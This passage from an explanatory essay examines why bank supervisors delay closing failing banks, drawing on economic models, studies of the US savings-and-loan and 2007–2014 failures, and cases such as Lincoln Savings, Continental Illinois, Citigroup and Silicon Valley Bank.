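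To address the broader problem, they recommend giving supervisors independence from politicians, a clear mandate to prevent future harm, and enough money and staff. They cite the American bank stress tests of 2009 as an example of a believable commitment. The Treasury offered capital to banks that could not raise it themselves, but on harsh terms, including a 9 per cent dividend and limits on executive pay, which encouraged banks to find private investors. In Europe, some banks operated for a time with too little capital, possibly because governments lacked the money or political support to step in. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia reported a capital ratio above 10 per cent in July 2011, three months before it collapsed.

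Martynova and colleagues assume full deposit insurance in their main model. Without full insurance, a firm commitment to intervene early could set off the pre-emptive runs that Schilling describes. Restricting banks before a crisis does not easily solve the problem either. *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation* (2015), a preliminary paper, models regulators who inject capital into banks during crises because closures harm society. As a result, banks borrow too much. A borrowing limit could correct this, but the regulator would want to loosen it once it was in place.

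### Banks that fail together

A supervisor may also keep failing banks open because no healthy bank is left to buy them. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, model two banks and a regulator who tries to maximise the banking industry's output minus the cost of public money. If one bank fails, the other can buy it and run it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who are worse at running banks, so the regulator may prefer a bailout. A bailout goes further than forbearance, but it also keeps open a bank that would have been sold had it failed alone.

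Suppose a failed bank's assets are worth 96 in the hands of another bank and 80 in the hands of outsiders. Selling to outsiders wastes 16. A bailout avoids that waste, but the government gives up the 80 from the sale. If raising 80 from taxpayers does damage worth 10 per cent of the sum, the bailout costs the economy 8 instead of 16, so an official who wants the best outcome for the public will choose it. The official would sell to outsiders if they could offer about 88 or more. The bailout would also be unnecessary if enough healthy banks had cash to buy the assets.

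Rescuing banks that fail together is a sensible choice for the regulator once they have failed, but it makes joint failure more likely. Suppose each of two banks has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they lend to different industries and their failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time, and each has a 9 per cent chance of surviving while the other fails, which lets it buy the other cheaply. If they lend to the same industry and always fail together, neither can buy the other, but the chance of a joint rescue rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The owners therefore lend to the same industry if a rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy the other bank cheaply.

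Acharya and Yorulmazer consider two ways to prevent this. The first is for the government to take most of the shares in any bank it rescues, so that the old owners gain little. But in the model, owners left with too small a share choose bad projects that benefit them personally, and the bank may end up worth less than if officials had liquidated it. Where that risk is high, the only solution is the second, a promise to liquidate banks that fail together. Once the banks failed, the regulator would want to break that promise, just as the supervisor in Mailath and Mester's model wants to abandon its threat to close a bank.

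Small banks have more reason than large ones to copy other banks. A large bank gains from being different because it can buy a small bank that fails, whereas a small bank usually cannot buy a large one and gains mostly from failing at the same time as it. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research by Jain and Gupta, which found that regional American banks followed the decisions of 24 large ones when lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982. This is consistent with the argument, but the regional banks may simply have thought that the large ones were better informed. Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledge other explanations for herding and leave the question of which matters most to further research.

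### When closing one bank harms another

None of the delays so far requires contagion, but contagion can give a reason to wait even to an honest supervisor that fears no blame and bears full responsibility for later losses. In the first example, suppose closing the bank would do harm worth 8 to other banks and their customers, and a failure next year would do the same harm. Closing now costs 12, which is the 4 missing from the bank plus the harm of 8. Waiting also costs an expected 12, which is 8 for the insurer plus half of the harm, because the bank fails only half the time. The supervisor should therefore wait only if the harm is greater than 8, twice the amount missing from the bank. If it expects the panic to be over by next year, so that a later failure would harm nobody else, it should wait if the harm today is greater than 4.

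Waiting can also be worthwhile because closure is hard to reverse, a point that Kasa and Spiegel credit to Demirgüç-Kunt and to Fries, Mella-Barral and Perraudin. Suppose a bank owes insured depositors 100 and holds assets of 96, which will turn out to be worth either 102 or 90 with equal chances. A hurried sale loses 5, so closing the bank now costs the insurer 9. Waiting costs nothing half the time and 15 the other half, an average of 7.5. The supervisor therefore does better to wait, provided it can stop the owners from gambling in the meantime.

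Morrison and White describe contagion that spreads through the regulator's reputation. In their model, banks do not lend to each other and deposits are uninsured, so depositors rely on the regulator to license only sound banks. When the regulator closes a bank as unsound, depositors learn that the regulator's screening may be poor and begin to doubt the other banks it has licensed.

Suppose 80 per cent of the banks a good regulator licenses are sound, compared with 50 per cent for a poor regulator, and depositors think there is a 60 per cent chance that theirs is good. They then expect 68 per cent of banks to be sound. If the regulator closes one bank, and both types of regulator are equally good at detecting unsound banks after licensing them, depositors lower their estimate of the chance that theirs is good to 37.5 per cent. They now expect about 61 per cent of banks to be sound.

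If depositors want at least a 65 per cent chance that a bank is sound, they withdraw from the other bank too. Society might benefit from keeping that bank open if the chance was above 55 per cent, because depositors receive only part of what successful lending produces. So a public-spirited regulator may secretly leave the unsound bank open, accepting a loss there to save the other one.

This argument applies only to regulators of middling reputation. If depositors were 95 per cent sure that their regulator was good, they would still expect about 76 per cent of banks to be sound after a closure and would not withdraw their money. A regulator with a very poor reputation licenses so many unsound banks that its banking system is not worth protecting. People who suspect secret rescues are also more reluctant to deposit money. Morrison and White conclude that a regulator with a weak reputation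 should have to act openly, while one with a middling reputation can do better with some secrecy.

Morrison and White use Britain as an illustration. Northern Rock suffered a run after the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding for it in 2007, while HBOS and RBS received secret support and did not suffer runs. Three banks in different circumstances are weak evidence, and some British politicians saw the secrecy as a cover-up. Outsiders would have trouble telling Morrison and White's regulator from Boot and Thakor's, because both keep quiet about a bad bank and both can say, sincerely or not, that they are protecting confidence in the others.

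The reason for delay that Morrison and White describe would disappear if depositors trusted the regulator enough to keep their money in other banks after a closure, or if insurance covered all deposits. It would also weaken if different regulators licensed different banks, because a closure would then damage confidence in fewer banks. Morrison and White suggest that separate regulators might explain why one study of banks between 1992 and 2004 found a relatively low risk of contagion between European countries, although countries differ in many other ways.

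### Telling the motives apart

Whether a model depends on contagion matters for a comparison with AI developers, which have no depositors to start a run.

| Model | Does the delay need contagion? | Does it need a self-interested official? |
|---|---|---|
| Kane | No | Yes |
| Boot and Thakor | No | Yes |
| Mailath and Mester | No, any large cost of closing will do | No |
| Acharya and Yorulmazer | No, but there must be too few good buyers | No |
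| Martynova and colleagues | No, and the harm from later failures is a reason to act | No, though blame can be one of the costs |
| Morrison and White | Yes, through depositors' trust in the regulator | No |

Some studies of real supervisors help separate these motives. Martynova and colleagues cite research by Brown and Dinç on emerging economies, and by Liu and Ngo on advanced ones, which found that politicians were less likely before an election to put public money into a troubled bank or resolve it. Fear of contagion alone would not explain this timing. Fear of blame, and the hope that someone else will have to deal with the problem, explain it better.

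Other evidence suggests less selfish motives. In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks, which allowed Agarwal and colleagues to compare how the two treated the same institutions. State supervisors were typically more lenient. According to Martynova and colleagues, further analysis linked this leniency to concern about local credit and to differences in resources rather than to officials hoping for jobs at the banks. This is evidence against one form of self-interest, but it does not rule out others, such as wanting to avoid blame for a shortage of local credit.

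Kasa and Spiegel propose a reason for leniency that doesn't depend on contagion or self-interest. A supervisor often cannot tell whether a bank is in trouble because its managers were careless or because the whole industry had a bad year. Comparing the bank with others helps separate the two causes. A bank with assets of 102 for every 100 of liabilities looks badly run if the average is 108, but mostly unlucky if the average is 103. A rule of closing banks that fall far enough below the average rewards careful managers and closes fewer banks in bad years than a fixed standard would.

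In this model the supervisor is tempted to be stricter than it promised. Once a bad year arrives and managers have made their decisions, the supervisor would like to close the unlucky banks too, before they start gambling for resurrection. In Mailath and Mester's model, by contrast, the supervisor has trouble being as strict as it promised.

Kasa and Spiegel tested their idea on more than 12,000 American commercial banks between 1992 and 1997. A bank's likelihood of closure depended on its own ratio of assets to liabilities and on the average ratio in its home state. This fits their theory, but the same pattern could appear if supervisors delayed closures because a weak local industry had too few buyers for failing banks, or because they did not want to reduce local lending further.

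## What delay cost: the savings-and-loan crisis and the bank failures of 2007–2014

American regulators delayed closing many failing institutions in the 1980s, mostly savings and loan associations, and again after 2007, mostly commercial banks. Economists have since tried to calculate what the delays cost, which requires estimating what would have happened if regulators had acted sooner. That estimate is usually the weakest part of the calculation.

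### The thrift crisis

S&Ls and savings banks, known as thrifts, took deposits from local people and lent most of the money as long mortgages at fixed rates. When interest rates rose to record levels around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. For example, a thrift with $100 million of mortgages at 8 per cent, $95 million of deposits at 11 per cent and $5 million of capital would lose almost $2.5 million a year before paying any staff. Its capital would last about two years. The industry's net worth fell by about a quarter in its worst years, 1981 and 1982, according to *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* (Hundtofte, 2017).

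The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured the S&Ls, had about $6 billion and 34 employees in 1980. Closing all its insolvent institutions would have cost at least $25 billion. The FDIC, which insured commercial banks and many savings banks, had $11 billion, more than 3,500 employees and a likely bill of about $11 billion. The government could have covered the FSLIC's shortfall from taxes, but it left the insolvent S&Ls open and loosened the rules so that fewer would be in breach.

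The FSLIC's parent agency, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, lowered the minimum capital ratio from 5 per cent of assets to 4 per cent in 1980 and to 3 per cent in January 1982. It also let S&Ls measure the requirement against their average assets over five years. If an S&L had grown from $100 million to $500 million in equal yearly steps, its average was $300 million, so it needed $9 million of capital, or 1.8 per cent of its current assets. A new S&L had 20 years to reach the minimum and could open with 0.15 per cent, or $150,000 per $100 million of assets. Owners who were property developers could contribute land of uncertain value instead of cash.

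Meanwhile, S&Ls could grow more easily. In 1980 the government began lifting the caps on the interest they could pay and raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000, so a weak S&L could attract insured money quickly by offering a high rate. In 1982 the Garn–St Germain Act let regulators overlook shortfalls in capital and let S&Ls make new kinds of loans. The Reagan administration was cutting the number of examiners at the same time.

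Waiting was defensible at first, because the losses came from high interest rates and the old mortgages regained some of their value when rates fell after 1982. But regulators encouraged insolvent S&Ls to grow when they should have stopped them from gambling. Many S&Ls put insured deposits into offices, housing developments and undeveloped land, and when those loans failed, lower interest rates could not make up the losses.

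In 1987 the Competitive Equality Banking Act authorised the FSLIC to borrow about $10.8 billion, much less than it needed. The act also required regulators to be lenient with well-managed thrifts in depressed regions, even if their capital had fallen to 0.5 per cent of assets. Congress reversed this policy in 1989 with a law that abolished the FSLIC and the Bank Board, cancelled existing forbearance agreements and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close insolvent thrifts with public money.

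FDIC researchers counted 1,043 failures between 1986 and 1995 among thrifts with $519 billion in assets. They put the total cost by the end of 1999 at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Closing the insolvent thrifts in the early 1980s might have cost between $25 billion and $100 billion, according to estimates that Hundtofte cites. The difference between these figures is not the cost of the delay, because the early estimates measured interest-rate losses when rates were near their peak, while the later total consists largely of bad loans, some of which thrifts made only because they had stayed open. The later total also includes losses from regional property slumps that would have hurt some lenders under any policy.

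### Lincoln Savings

In 1984 American Continental, a Phoenix property company run by Charles Keating, bought Lincoln Savings, a California S&L. Lincoln moved its money out of home loans and into land, hotels, shares and high-yield bonds. A 1985 rule limited such direct investments, and examiners from the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco found that Lincoln had exceeded the limit by about $600 million.

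On 9 April 1987, five US senators questioned the San Francisco regulators about their ongoing examination of Lincoln. The senators were Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, and newspapers later called them the Keating Five. Keating had given or raised about $1.3 million for their campaigns and political causes. The regulators told the senators they intended to refer Lincoln to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

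In May 1987 the San Francisco regulators recommended that the Bank Board seize Lincoln. The Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, left office that summer. Under his successor, Danny Wall, the Board took the case away from San Francisco and ordered a new examination. It seized Lincoln on 14 April 1989, almost two years after the recommendation and one day after American Continental filed for bankruptcy.

The failure cost the government about $3 billion. Lincoln's branches had also sold their customers uninsured bonds issued by American Continental, and more than 20,000 people lost money on them. The Senate's ethics committee reprimanded Cranston and criticised the other four to varying degrees.

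It is hard to say how much of the delay the senators caused. The Board had other reasons to hesitate, since Keating fought the regulators in court, Lincoln's auditors had approved accounts that showed profits, and the FSLIC was short of money. But the Board was unusually well informed. Its own regulators had examined Lincoln for about a year and recommended seizure in writing, so a lack of warning cannot explain the delay.

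### State economies during and after forbearance

Leaving weak lenders open might still have helped the wider economy by keeping credit available. Hundtofte tested this by comparing American states. For each state and year from 1984 to 1988, he calculated the share of bank and thrift assets held by institutions with too little capital (below 3 per cent, in his description) that regulators had left open, then added up the five years. The average state's total was 0.79, or about 16 per cent of its banking assets in a typical year.

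Simply comparing lenient and strict states could mislead, because regulators may have been lenient where they expected trouble or recovery. Hundtofte therefore looked for causes of leniency unrelated to a state's prospects in the 1980s. One was whether the state had historically offered savings bank charters. Only 19 states had done so by the early 1900s, and their savings banks came under the FDIC, which could afford to close them. The other was how lenient regulators were elsewhere in the same supervisory district. Some of the twelve districts closed failed S&Ls much more slowly than others.

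While the leniency lasted, Hundtofte found no consistent difference in economic growth between lenient and strict states. After it ended in 1989, lenient states grew more slowly. A state one standard deviation higher on his measure of forbearance, equivalent to about 9 per cent more of its banking assets each year, grew about one percentage point less per year, when average growth was 3 per cent. The pattern is clearer in house prices, which rose about 2.2 points a year faster in a state at the 75th percentile of forbearance than in one at the 25th during the lenient period, and about 4.5 points a year more slowly after 1989.

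Lenders in the lenient states had put more money into property. One standard deviation more forbearance was associated with a share of high-risk property loans about 15 points higher and a rise of about 1.2 points in the apartment vacancy rate, as banks financed new buildings while existing ones stood empty.

Among the institutions below the 3 per cent line in Hundtofte's data, those with more capital held more high-risk loans, whereas the gambling model predicts most of this lending from those with the least capital. The institutions closer to the line may have been gambling to get back above it. Better-capitalised banks in lenient states also held more of these loans, perhaps because they had to compete with desperate rivals. If so, leaving an insolvent lender open can also damage sound ones. Regulators who hesitate to close a bank do not usually have this kind of contagion in mind.

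Fraud such as Keating's does not explain the pattern either. Hundtofte found no strong link between a state's forbearance and the losses in cases that led to criminal prosecution.

These findings assume that the two historical accidents affected growth only through bank closures. Hundtofte checked that they did not predict a state's size, its industries (with minor exceptions) or its sensitivity to earlier recessions. His method cannot fully rule out that some of the later slump came from the way the leniency ended, because the 1989 law that ended it also closed hundreds of lenders and withdrew their new lending powers shortly before a national recession. The link to slower growth remained when he controlled for the total amount of failures, so the way the policy ended is less likely to be the whole explanation.

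The timing also helps explain why earlier research reached milder conclusions. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues, whose comparison of countries Hundtofte describes, found that forbearance was associated with slightly faster growth during crises. American data that stopped before the clean-up would have given much the same impression.

Japan in the 1990s is the usual example of long-term harm from forbearance. Regulators there were slow to recognise losses, and banks kept lending to unprofitable companies, which held back healthier competitors. In the United States, by contrast, states with lenient regulators both created and destroyed jobs faster than others. In both countries, though, banks funded projects they should have refused.

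### Reading regulators' motives from their choices

Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015), in *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, used a statistical model of regulators' decisions to infer why they waited. Suppose closing a bank today would cost the insurer $10 million and waiting would cost an expected $14 million. If regulators in that position usually wait, they are behaving as though closure had some other drawback at least as bad as losing $4 million, which could be harm to the public or trouble for themselves.

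Kang and colleagues found that regulators wanted to defer costs, disliked closing the largest and smallest troubled banks, and responded to political influence. *Study delves into regulators' decision-making in bank closures* (2015), a University of Texas at Dallas news release, reports that these tendencies appeared in 1986–1992 but had disappeared by 2008–2012. Wardlaw credits the regulators, who examined their own record after the earlier crisis and changed how they worked.

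The method is weak because it attributes any delay the model cannot explain to regulators' preferences. If regulators had good private reasons to expect a bank to recover, the method would wrongly attribute their delay to reluctance. If they thought a bank was healthier than it was, the method would make the opposite error, because waiting would look sensible.

Regulators elsewhere have also been slower to act when many banks were in trouble. Brown and Dinç studied bank failures in 21 emerging economies in the 1990s and found that a government was less likely to close or take over a failing bank when the rest of the banking system was weak, especially if the government had a large budget deficit. This fits Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument that officials rescue banks that fail together. But the link with deficits also suggests a simpler explanation, that governments short of money delay closing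 banks because closure is expensive, as the American government did with the FSLIC.

### The price of waiting after 2007

Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, concluded that delay was costly in the next crisis too, which suggests that regulators had not lost their reluctance by 2008. They studied 433 commercial banks that the FDIC closed between 2007 and 2014, at an estimated cost to the FDIC of $49.8 billion. By their calculation, delay accounted for as much as $18.5 billion of this, or 37 per cent.

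The calculation compares the actual closures with those under a hypothetical rule that closes a bank when its capital, after a stricter allowance for bad loans, falls below 2 per cent of assets. For example, a bank might report assets of 100 and capital of 6, while still valuing at 10 some loans that borrowers have stopped repaying. If those loans are really worth 5, the bank's capital is 1 and regulators would close it under the rule, even though its reported capital is three times the minimum. According to a summary from Florida Atlantic University, the 433 banks fell below the 2 per cent threshold an average of 12 to 18 months before regulators closed them.

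Cole and White blame banks' accounting more than the regulators. US law already tied closure to capital ratios, but the banks were slow to write down bad loans, so their published ratios stayed too high for too long. Cole and White want banks to recognise losses earlier, or regulators to use a ratio that penalises loans on which borrowers have stopped paying. The accounting explanation would reconcile their result with Wardlaw's account of the second period. Regulators who are no longer reluctant to close banks can still close them late if they wait for capital ratios to fall, because those ratios depend on when the banks report their losses.

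The true cost of delay could be smaller than $18.5 billion, because Cole and White studied only banks that eventually closed. Some other banks probably crossed the same line and recovered. The rule would have closed them too, and the calculation leaves out the cost of doing so. If half as many banks had recovered as failed, for instance, regulators following the rule would have had to sell about 217 more banks.

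Closing banks a year or more earlier would also have put still more of them up for sale while buyers were scarce, and the FDIC would have recovered less on each one. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) reports that failed banks drew, on average, two to three times as many bidders in 2012–2014 as in 2009–2011.

Another possible explanation for the size of the FDIC's losses is how it sold failed banks. Since 2008 it has usually arranged sales that protect every depositor, including those with more than the insured amount. *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?* (Ohlrogge 2025) estimates that the rise of these rescues coincided with at least $45 billion in additional costs over fifteen years, of which only $4 billion went to uninsured depositors. This estimate covers a longer period than Cole and White's and may count some of the same money, so the two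 should not be added together. But if these sales made failures more expensive, closing the banks earlier would have saved less than it appears.

### What supervisors knew

Correia and colleagues used confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations between 2000 and 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks failed. After each examination, supervisors rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). The average rating was about 1.8 for all banks and 4.5 for banks in their last year before failure. In that last year, 70 per cent had a 5 and only 7 per cent had a 1 or 2. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a 2 when it failed, was a rare exception.

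The ratings predict bank failures well a year ahead. Given two randomly chosen banks, one that will fail within a year and one that will not, the ratings identify the failing bank about 96 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Four to five years ahead, they do so only about 66 per cent of the time in new data, compared with about 78 per cent for a forecast that uses only the banks' published figures. In a presentation of their results, Correia and colleagues call the ratings "reactive, rather than proactive". More than half of the ratings that failing banks received in their last five years were a 1 or 2.

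In a bank's last year, supervisors who knew it was in trouble examined it about every six months instead of every 14, and stayed for 51 days instead of 31. They also made banks correct their accounts. Capital in failing banks fell by about 9 per cent of assets over the five years before failure, and about 4 points of that appeared only in revised accounts. After an examination in the last year, a bank had a 30 per cent chance of revising its capital downwards. This supports Cole and White's complaint that the original figures made banks look too healthy. It also means that the legal trigger for strong action depended partly on how hard examiners pressed the bank over its loans.

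Still, supervisors who knew that a bank was in trouble did not know that it would fail. A bank rated 5, the worst possible rating, had about a 30 per cent chance of failing within three years. Some of the banks that survived may have done so because supervisors intervened, and others because a buyer appeared or supervisors left them open. Closing every bank at its first 5 would have shut many that did not fail, which is the main difficulty for any estimate based only on the banks that failed.

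### What happened when the examiner was stricter

Banks that receive strict supervision are usually weaker to begin with, so comparing them with other banks shows little about the effects of strictness. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by using the rotation between federal examiners and the more lenient state ones, which Agarwal and colleagues had studied earlier. If a bank's last examination before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008 had been state-led, the next one was likely to be federal. Some banks therefore got a stricter examiner by chance at the start of the crisis. The effect of that examination lasted because overstretched supervisors concentrated on the banks they had already marked as troubled.

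The comparison covers about 3,600 state-chartered banks.

| Outcome | Effect of a stricter examiner | Average for the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, 2008–2013 | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Share of banks that failed, 2008–2013 | 3.2 points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to closure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| FDIC's loss, as a share of the failed bank's assets | 9.2 points lower | 22% |
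| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to end of 2013 | 5.8 points lower | 14% |
| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to end of 2018 | 0.5 points lower (no clear effect) | 49% |

Stricter examiners closed banks more than a year sooner, and each failure cost the FDIC less. The saving per failure is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 116 failures and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The saving also has several possible causes. Banks under stricter supervision paid out less in dividends, which left more money to absorb losses, and more accurate accounts may have attracted better bids.

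Correia and colleagues attribute about 3.2 of the 9.2 points to speed itself. That would be about 15 per cent of the average cost of a failure, for a delay of about 14 months. Cole and White's maximum for a delay of similar length is 37 per cent, more than twice as high. Correia and colleagues treat 3.2 points as an upper limit because banks with larger losses probably fail faster. But that would make some quick closures expensive and hide part of the benefit of speed, so the true figure could well be higher, which would narrow the gap between the two studies.

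Another reason each failure cost less is that strict examiners probably closed healthier banks. The insurer's total bill can still rise because more banks fail. In an invented example of 1,000 banks with assets of 100 each, 20 banks fail under lenient examiners and each costs the insurer 28, for a total of 560. Under strict examiners, 52 fail and each costs 19, for a total of 988, about three-quarters more. The differences between the two cases match the estimated effects of 32 more failures per 1,000 banks and a cost per failure that is 9 percentage points of assets lower.

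So the evidence that strict supervision makes each failure cheaper does not show that strict supervision saved the insurance fund money overall. The real total could differ, since banks vary in size and some leniently supervised banks may have failed after 2013. But some of the additional banks closed under strict examiners would probably have survived under lenient ones. Correia and colleagues do not claim to know whether American supervisors close too many banks or too few.

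Stricter examiners also reduced lending for a time. By the end of 2013, loans at their banks had grown 5.8 percentage points less, and the banks had about 3 per cent fewer branches and 2 per cent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. By 2018 the difference in total lending had disappeared. The comparison covers only banks with figures for both dates and so presumably omits those that had closed, which means it may understate the credit that borrowers lost in the meantime.

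Some of the lost lending was probably not worth keeping. Banks sometimes lend more to a borrower who cannot repay, so the old loan does not appear to be in default, and a strict examiner stops this. But lending to businesses also fell, even though business loans had defaulted less than property loans during the crisis. Correia and colleagues therefore think some creditworthy borrowers lost out too, and they accept that temporary forbearance can be the best policy in a crisis.

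This agrees with one of Hundtofte's findings, that leniency supports lending while it lasts. Lenders given leniency used the time differently in the two crises. Thrifts in the 1980s had new powers, few examiners and deposit insurance that had just become more generous, and they expanded into property. After 2008, examiners visited small banks more often as the banks' condition worsened, and nobody was urging the banks to grow.

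The comparison of strict and lenient examiners covered only banks with assets under $10 billion. Larger banks do not rotate between federal and state examiners, so there is no similar natural experiment to show how stricter examiners would have affected them.

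## Why the largest banks were given more time

Authorities have closed few very large banks, so the evidence comes from individual cases, mostly from official reports written after the damage was done. These reports are good evidence of what supervisors knew and which powers they left unused, but weaker evidence of their motives, because the investigators wrote with hindsight and seldom had records of what supervisors had said to one another.

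### Continental Illinois and the eleven largest banks

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank with about $40 billion in assets, was the seventh-largest in the United States. It lent heavily to oil and gas companies and bought about $1 billion of such loans from Penn Square, a small bank in Oklahoma. After Penn Square failed in July 1982, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervised both banks, could see that many of these loans were bad. Continental stayed open and kept paying dividends, and in early 1984 it sold its profitable credit-card business, which helped it avoid reporting a loss. The Comptroller had been able to order banks to stop unsafe practices since 1966, so it could have tried to stop the dividends well before the crisis.

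Illinois law restricted branches, so Continental had few ordinary depositors and relied on large short-term deposits from companies and foreign banks, most of them far above the insurance limit. In May 1984 rumours of bankruptcy started a run, and Continental lost about $6 billion in ten days. The authorities arranged $2 billion of new capital, and the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and general creditor in full. It later took an 80 per cent stake in the bank. The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion.

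That September the Comptroller, Todd Conover, told a House committee that a failure in which depositors and creditors lost money could have caused a national or even international crisis. He also indicated that regulators would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail in that way. Stewart McKinney, a congressman on the committee, replied that the country had a new kind of bank, one "too big to fail".

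Conover's main evidence was that about 2,300 smaller banks had money at Continental, and 66 of them had deposited more than their entire capital. Congressional staff later calculated that 27 banks would have become insolvent if depositors had lost 60 cents on the dollar, and none if they had lost 10 cents. Direct losses were therefore a weaker reason for the rescue than Conover suggested, although the calculation leaves out the chance that depositors would have run from other large banks with bad loans.

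The delay between 1982 and 1984 was forbearance, and the guarantee in May 1984 was a bailout. The testimony may have done more lasting harm than either, because the creditors of the largest banks learned from it in advance that they would probably not lose money. O'Hara and Shaw found that the share prices of the eleven banks rose after the testimony.

### Washington Mutual, Lehman Brothers and Citigroup

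Washington Mutual was the largest thrift in the country, with about $300 billion in assets. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2011 that examiners from the Office of Thrift Supervision had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. The agency could have issued formal orders to correct the bank's mortgage lending, but it relied on the managers' promises to improve. It also obstructed the FDIC, which wanted to do its own examination and give the bank a worse rating.

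Fear of contagion cannot explain the agency's leniency in the early years, when Washington Mutual was profitable and nobody expected it to fail. The bank's fees supplied at least 12 per cent of the agency's revenue, and the agency's director described the bank's chief executive in an email as "my largest constituent". The leniency looks like regulatory capture, though rising house prices also made bad mortgages look sound, because a borrower who could not pay could sell the house.

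In September 2008 depositors withdrew almost $17 billion from Washington Mutual in under two weeks, and regulators closed the bank on 25 September. JPMorgan Chase bought it and took over all its deposits, so the largest bank failure in American history cost the insurance fund nothing, though the bank's bondholders lost money. On 26 September depositors began leaving Wachovia, a larger bank with similar mortgages. Officials soon agreed to exempt Wachovia from the FDIC's least-cost rule by invoking the systemic risk exception.

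Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, filed for bankruptcy ten days before Washington Mutual closed. It was not an insured bank, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised it. A court-appointed examiner later reported that SEC staff knew Lehman was exceeding its own risk limits and did not intervene. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve said they had no legal power to save Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral for a loan. The economist Laurence Ball argues that it had enough. If the officials were right, they did not choose to let Lehman fail.

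On 16 September a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt announced that it could not repay its investors in full, and the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. In October the G7 finance ministers promised to prevent the failure of systemically important institutions. Officials have cited Lehman ever since as the reason not to let a large firm fail. But Lehman went into an ordinary, unprepared bankruptcy, without a bridge company to keep its contracts running, during a housing collapse that was already ruining other lenders. So its failure is better evidence against closing a large firm without a plan than against closing one at all.

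By November 2008 Citigroup, with about $2 trillion in assets, was losing the confidence of its creditors. Over one weekend officials used the systemic risk exception again, this time to keep the company open. They guaranteed losses on about $300 billion of its assets and added $20 billion of capital to the $25 billion it had received in October. SIGTARP, the special inspector general for the Treasury's rescue programme, reported in 2011 that the decision was based partly on "gut instinct and fear of the unknown". Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, told the investigators that her agency could not check the New York Fed's warning about global markets because it had no information of its own.

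The FDIC had the power to take over Citigroup's American bank but not its parent company, and it had no tested way of closing a group that operated in about a hundred countries. It therefore had fewer options than the phrase "too big to fail" suggests. The government ended the guarantee a year later without paying out on it and made a profit on its Citigroup shares. That does not prove the decision was right, since the same officials were supporting the whole market in which Citigroup recovered.

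The Treasury put more than $200 billion into hundreds of banks, including Citigroup, in 2008 and 2009, and several very large ones might well have failed without it (Tarullo 2026, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*). In 2008 the government mostly gave the largest banks time by giving them money.

### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size in a few years, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies and their investors. Ninety-four per cent of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45 per cent across the industry. The bank put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut their value by roughly 6 per cent. It dropped its protection against rising rates just as rates rose, and it had no chief risk officer for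 most of its last year.

At the end of 2022 the bank reported $15 billion of equity. If it had valued its bonds at market prices, its equity would have been minus $3 billion. Capital rules for a bank of its size let it leave out the losses on these bonds, so its reported capital was well above the minimum.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors saw some of its problems before it failed. In a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, and published seven weeks after the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that staff had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix those they identified. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors began work on an informal enforcement agreement in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank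 failed the following March.

Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who oversaw the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation as a governor from 2009 to 2017, describes two episodes that came closer to forbearance. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive the withdrawals its own stress test predicted over thirty days, but it held too few. Its managers argued that the shortfall was "operational" and not "real", the supervisors seem to have accepted this, and nobody took action. In the second episode, the bank's models showed too much risk from interest rates and withdrawals, and the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments. The supervisors again did not respond quickly or firmly.

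Supervisors did not decide to leave an insolvent bank open in either episode. As far as the published documents show, nobody at the Federal Reserve had realized that the bank was close to insolvency. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors had even been reassured by the bank's growing holdings of government bonds, which are safe from default but lose value when interest rates rise. A model used by staff in Washington indicated a possible cash shortage, but nobody followed up.

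On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a bond sale and a plan to raise capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and by that evening they had asked for about $100 billion more. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Supervisors had less than two days once the run began, so they could have intervened usefully only in the months before, when the bank looked profitable.

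### Signature, First Republic and the systemic risk exception

Signature Bank had also grown fast and relied on large uninsured deposits, many of them from cryptocurrency companies. The FDIC, its federal supervisor, later said it had struggled to fill its team for the bank and that some of the staff lacked the experience to keep up with the bank's rapid changes. As at Silicon Valley Bank, examiners found problems but were slow to insist that the bank fix them.

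When officials closed the two banks that weekend, they used the same exception that had kept Citigroup and its owners in business in 2008. In 2023 it protected depositors, while shareholders lost their investment and managers lost their jobs. Using the exception this way makes forbearance less likely, but it also gives large depositors reason to think they need not watch their bank. That removes one of the pressures that might have restrained Silicon Valley Bank earlier.

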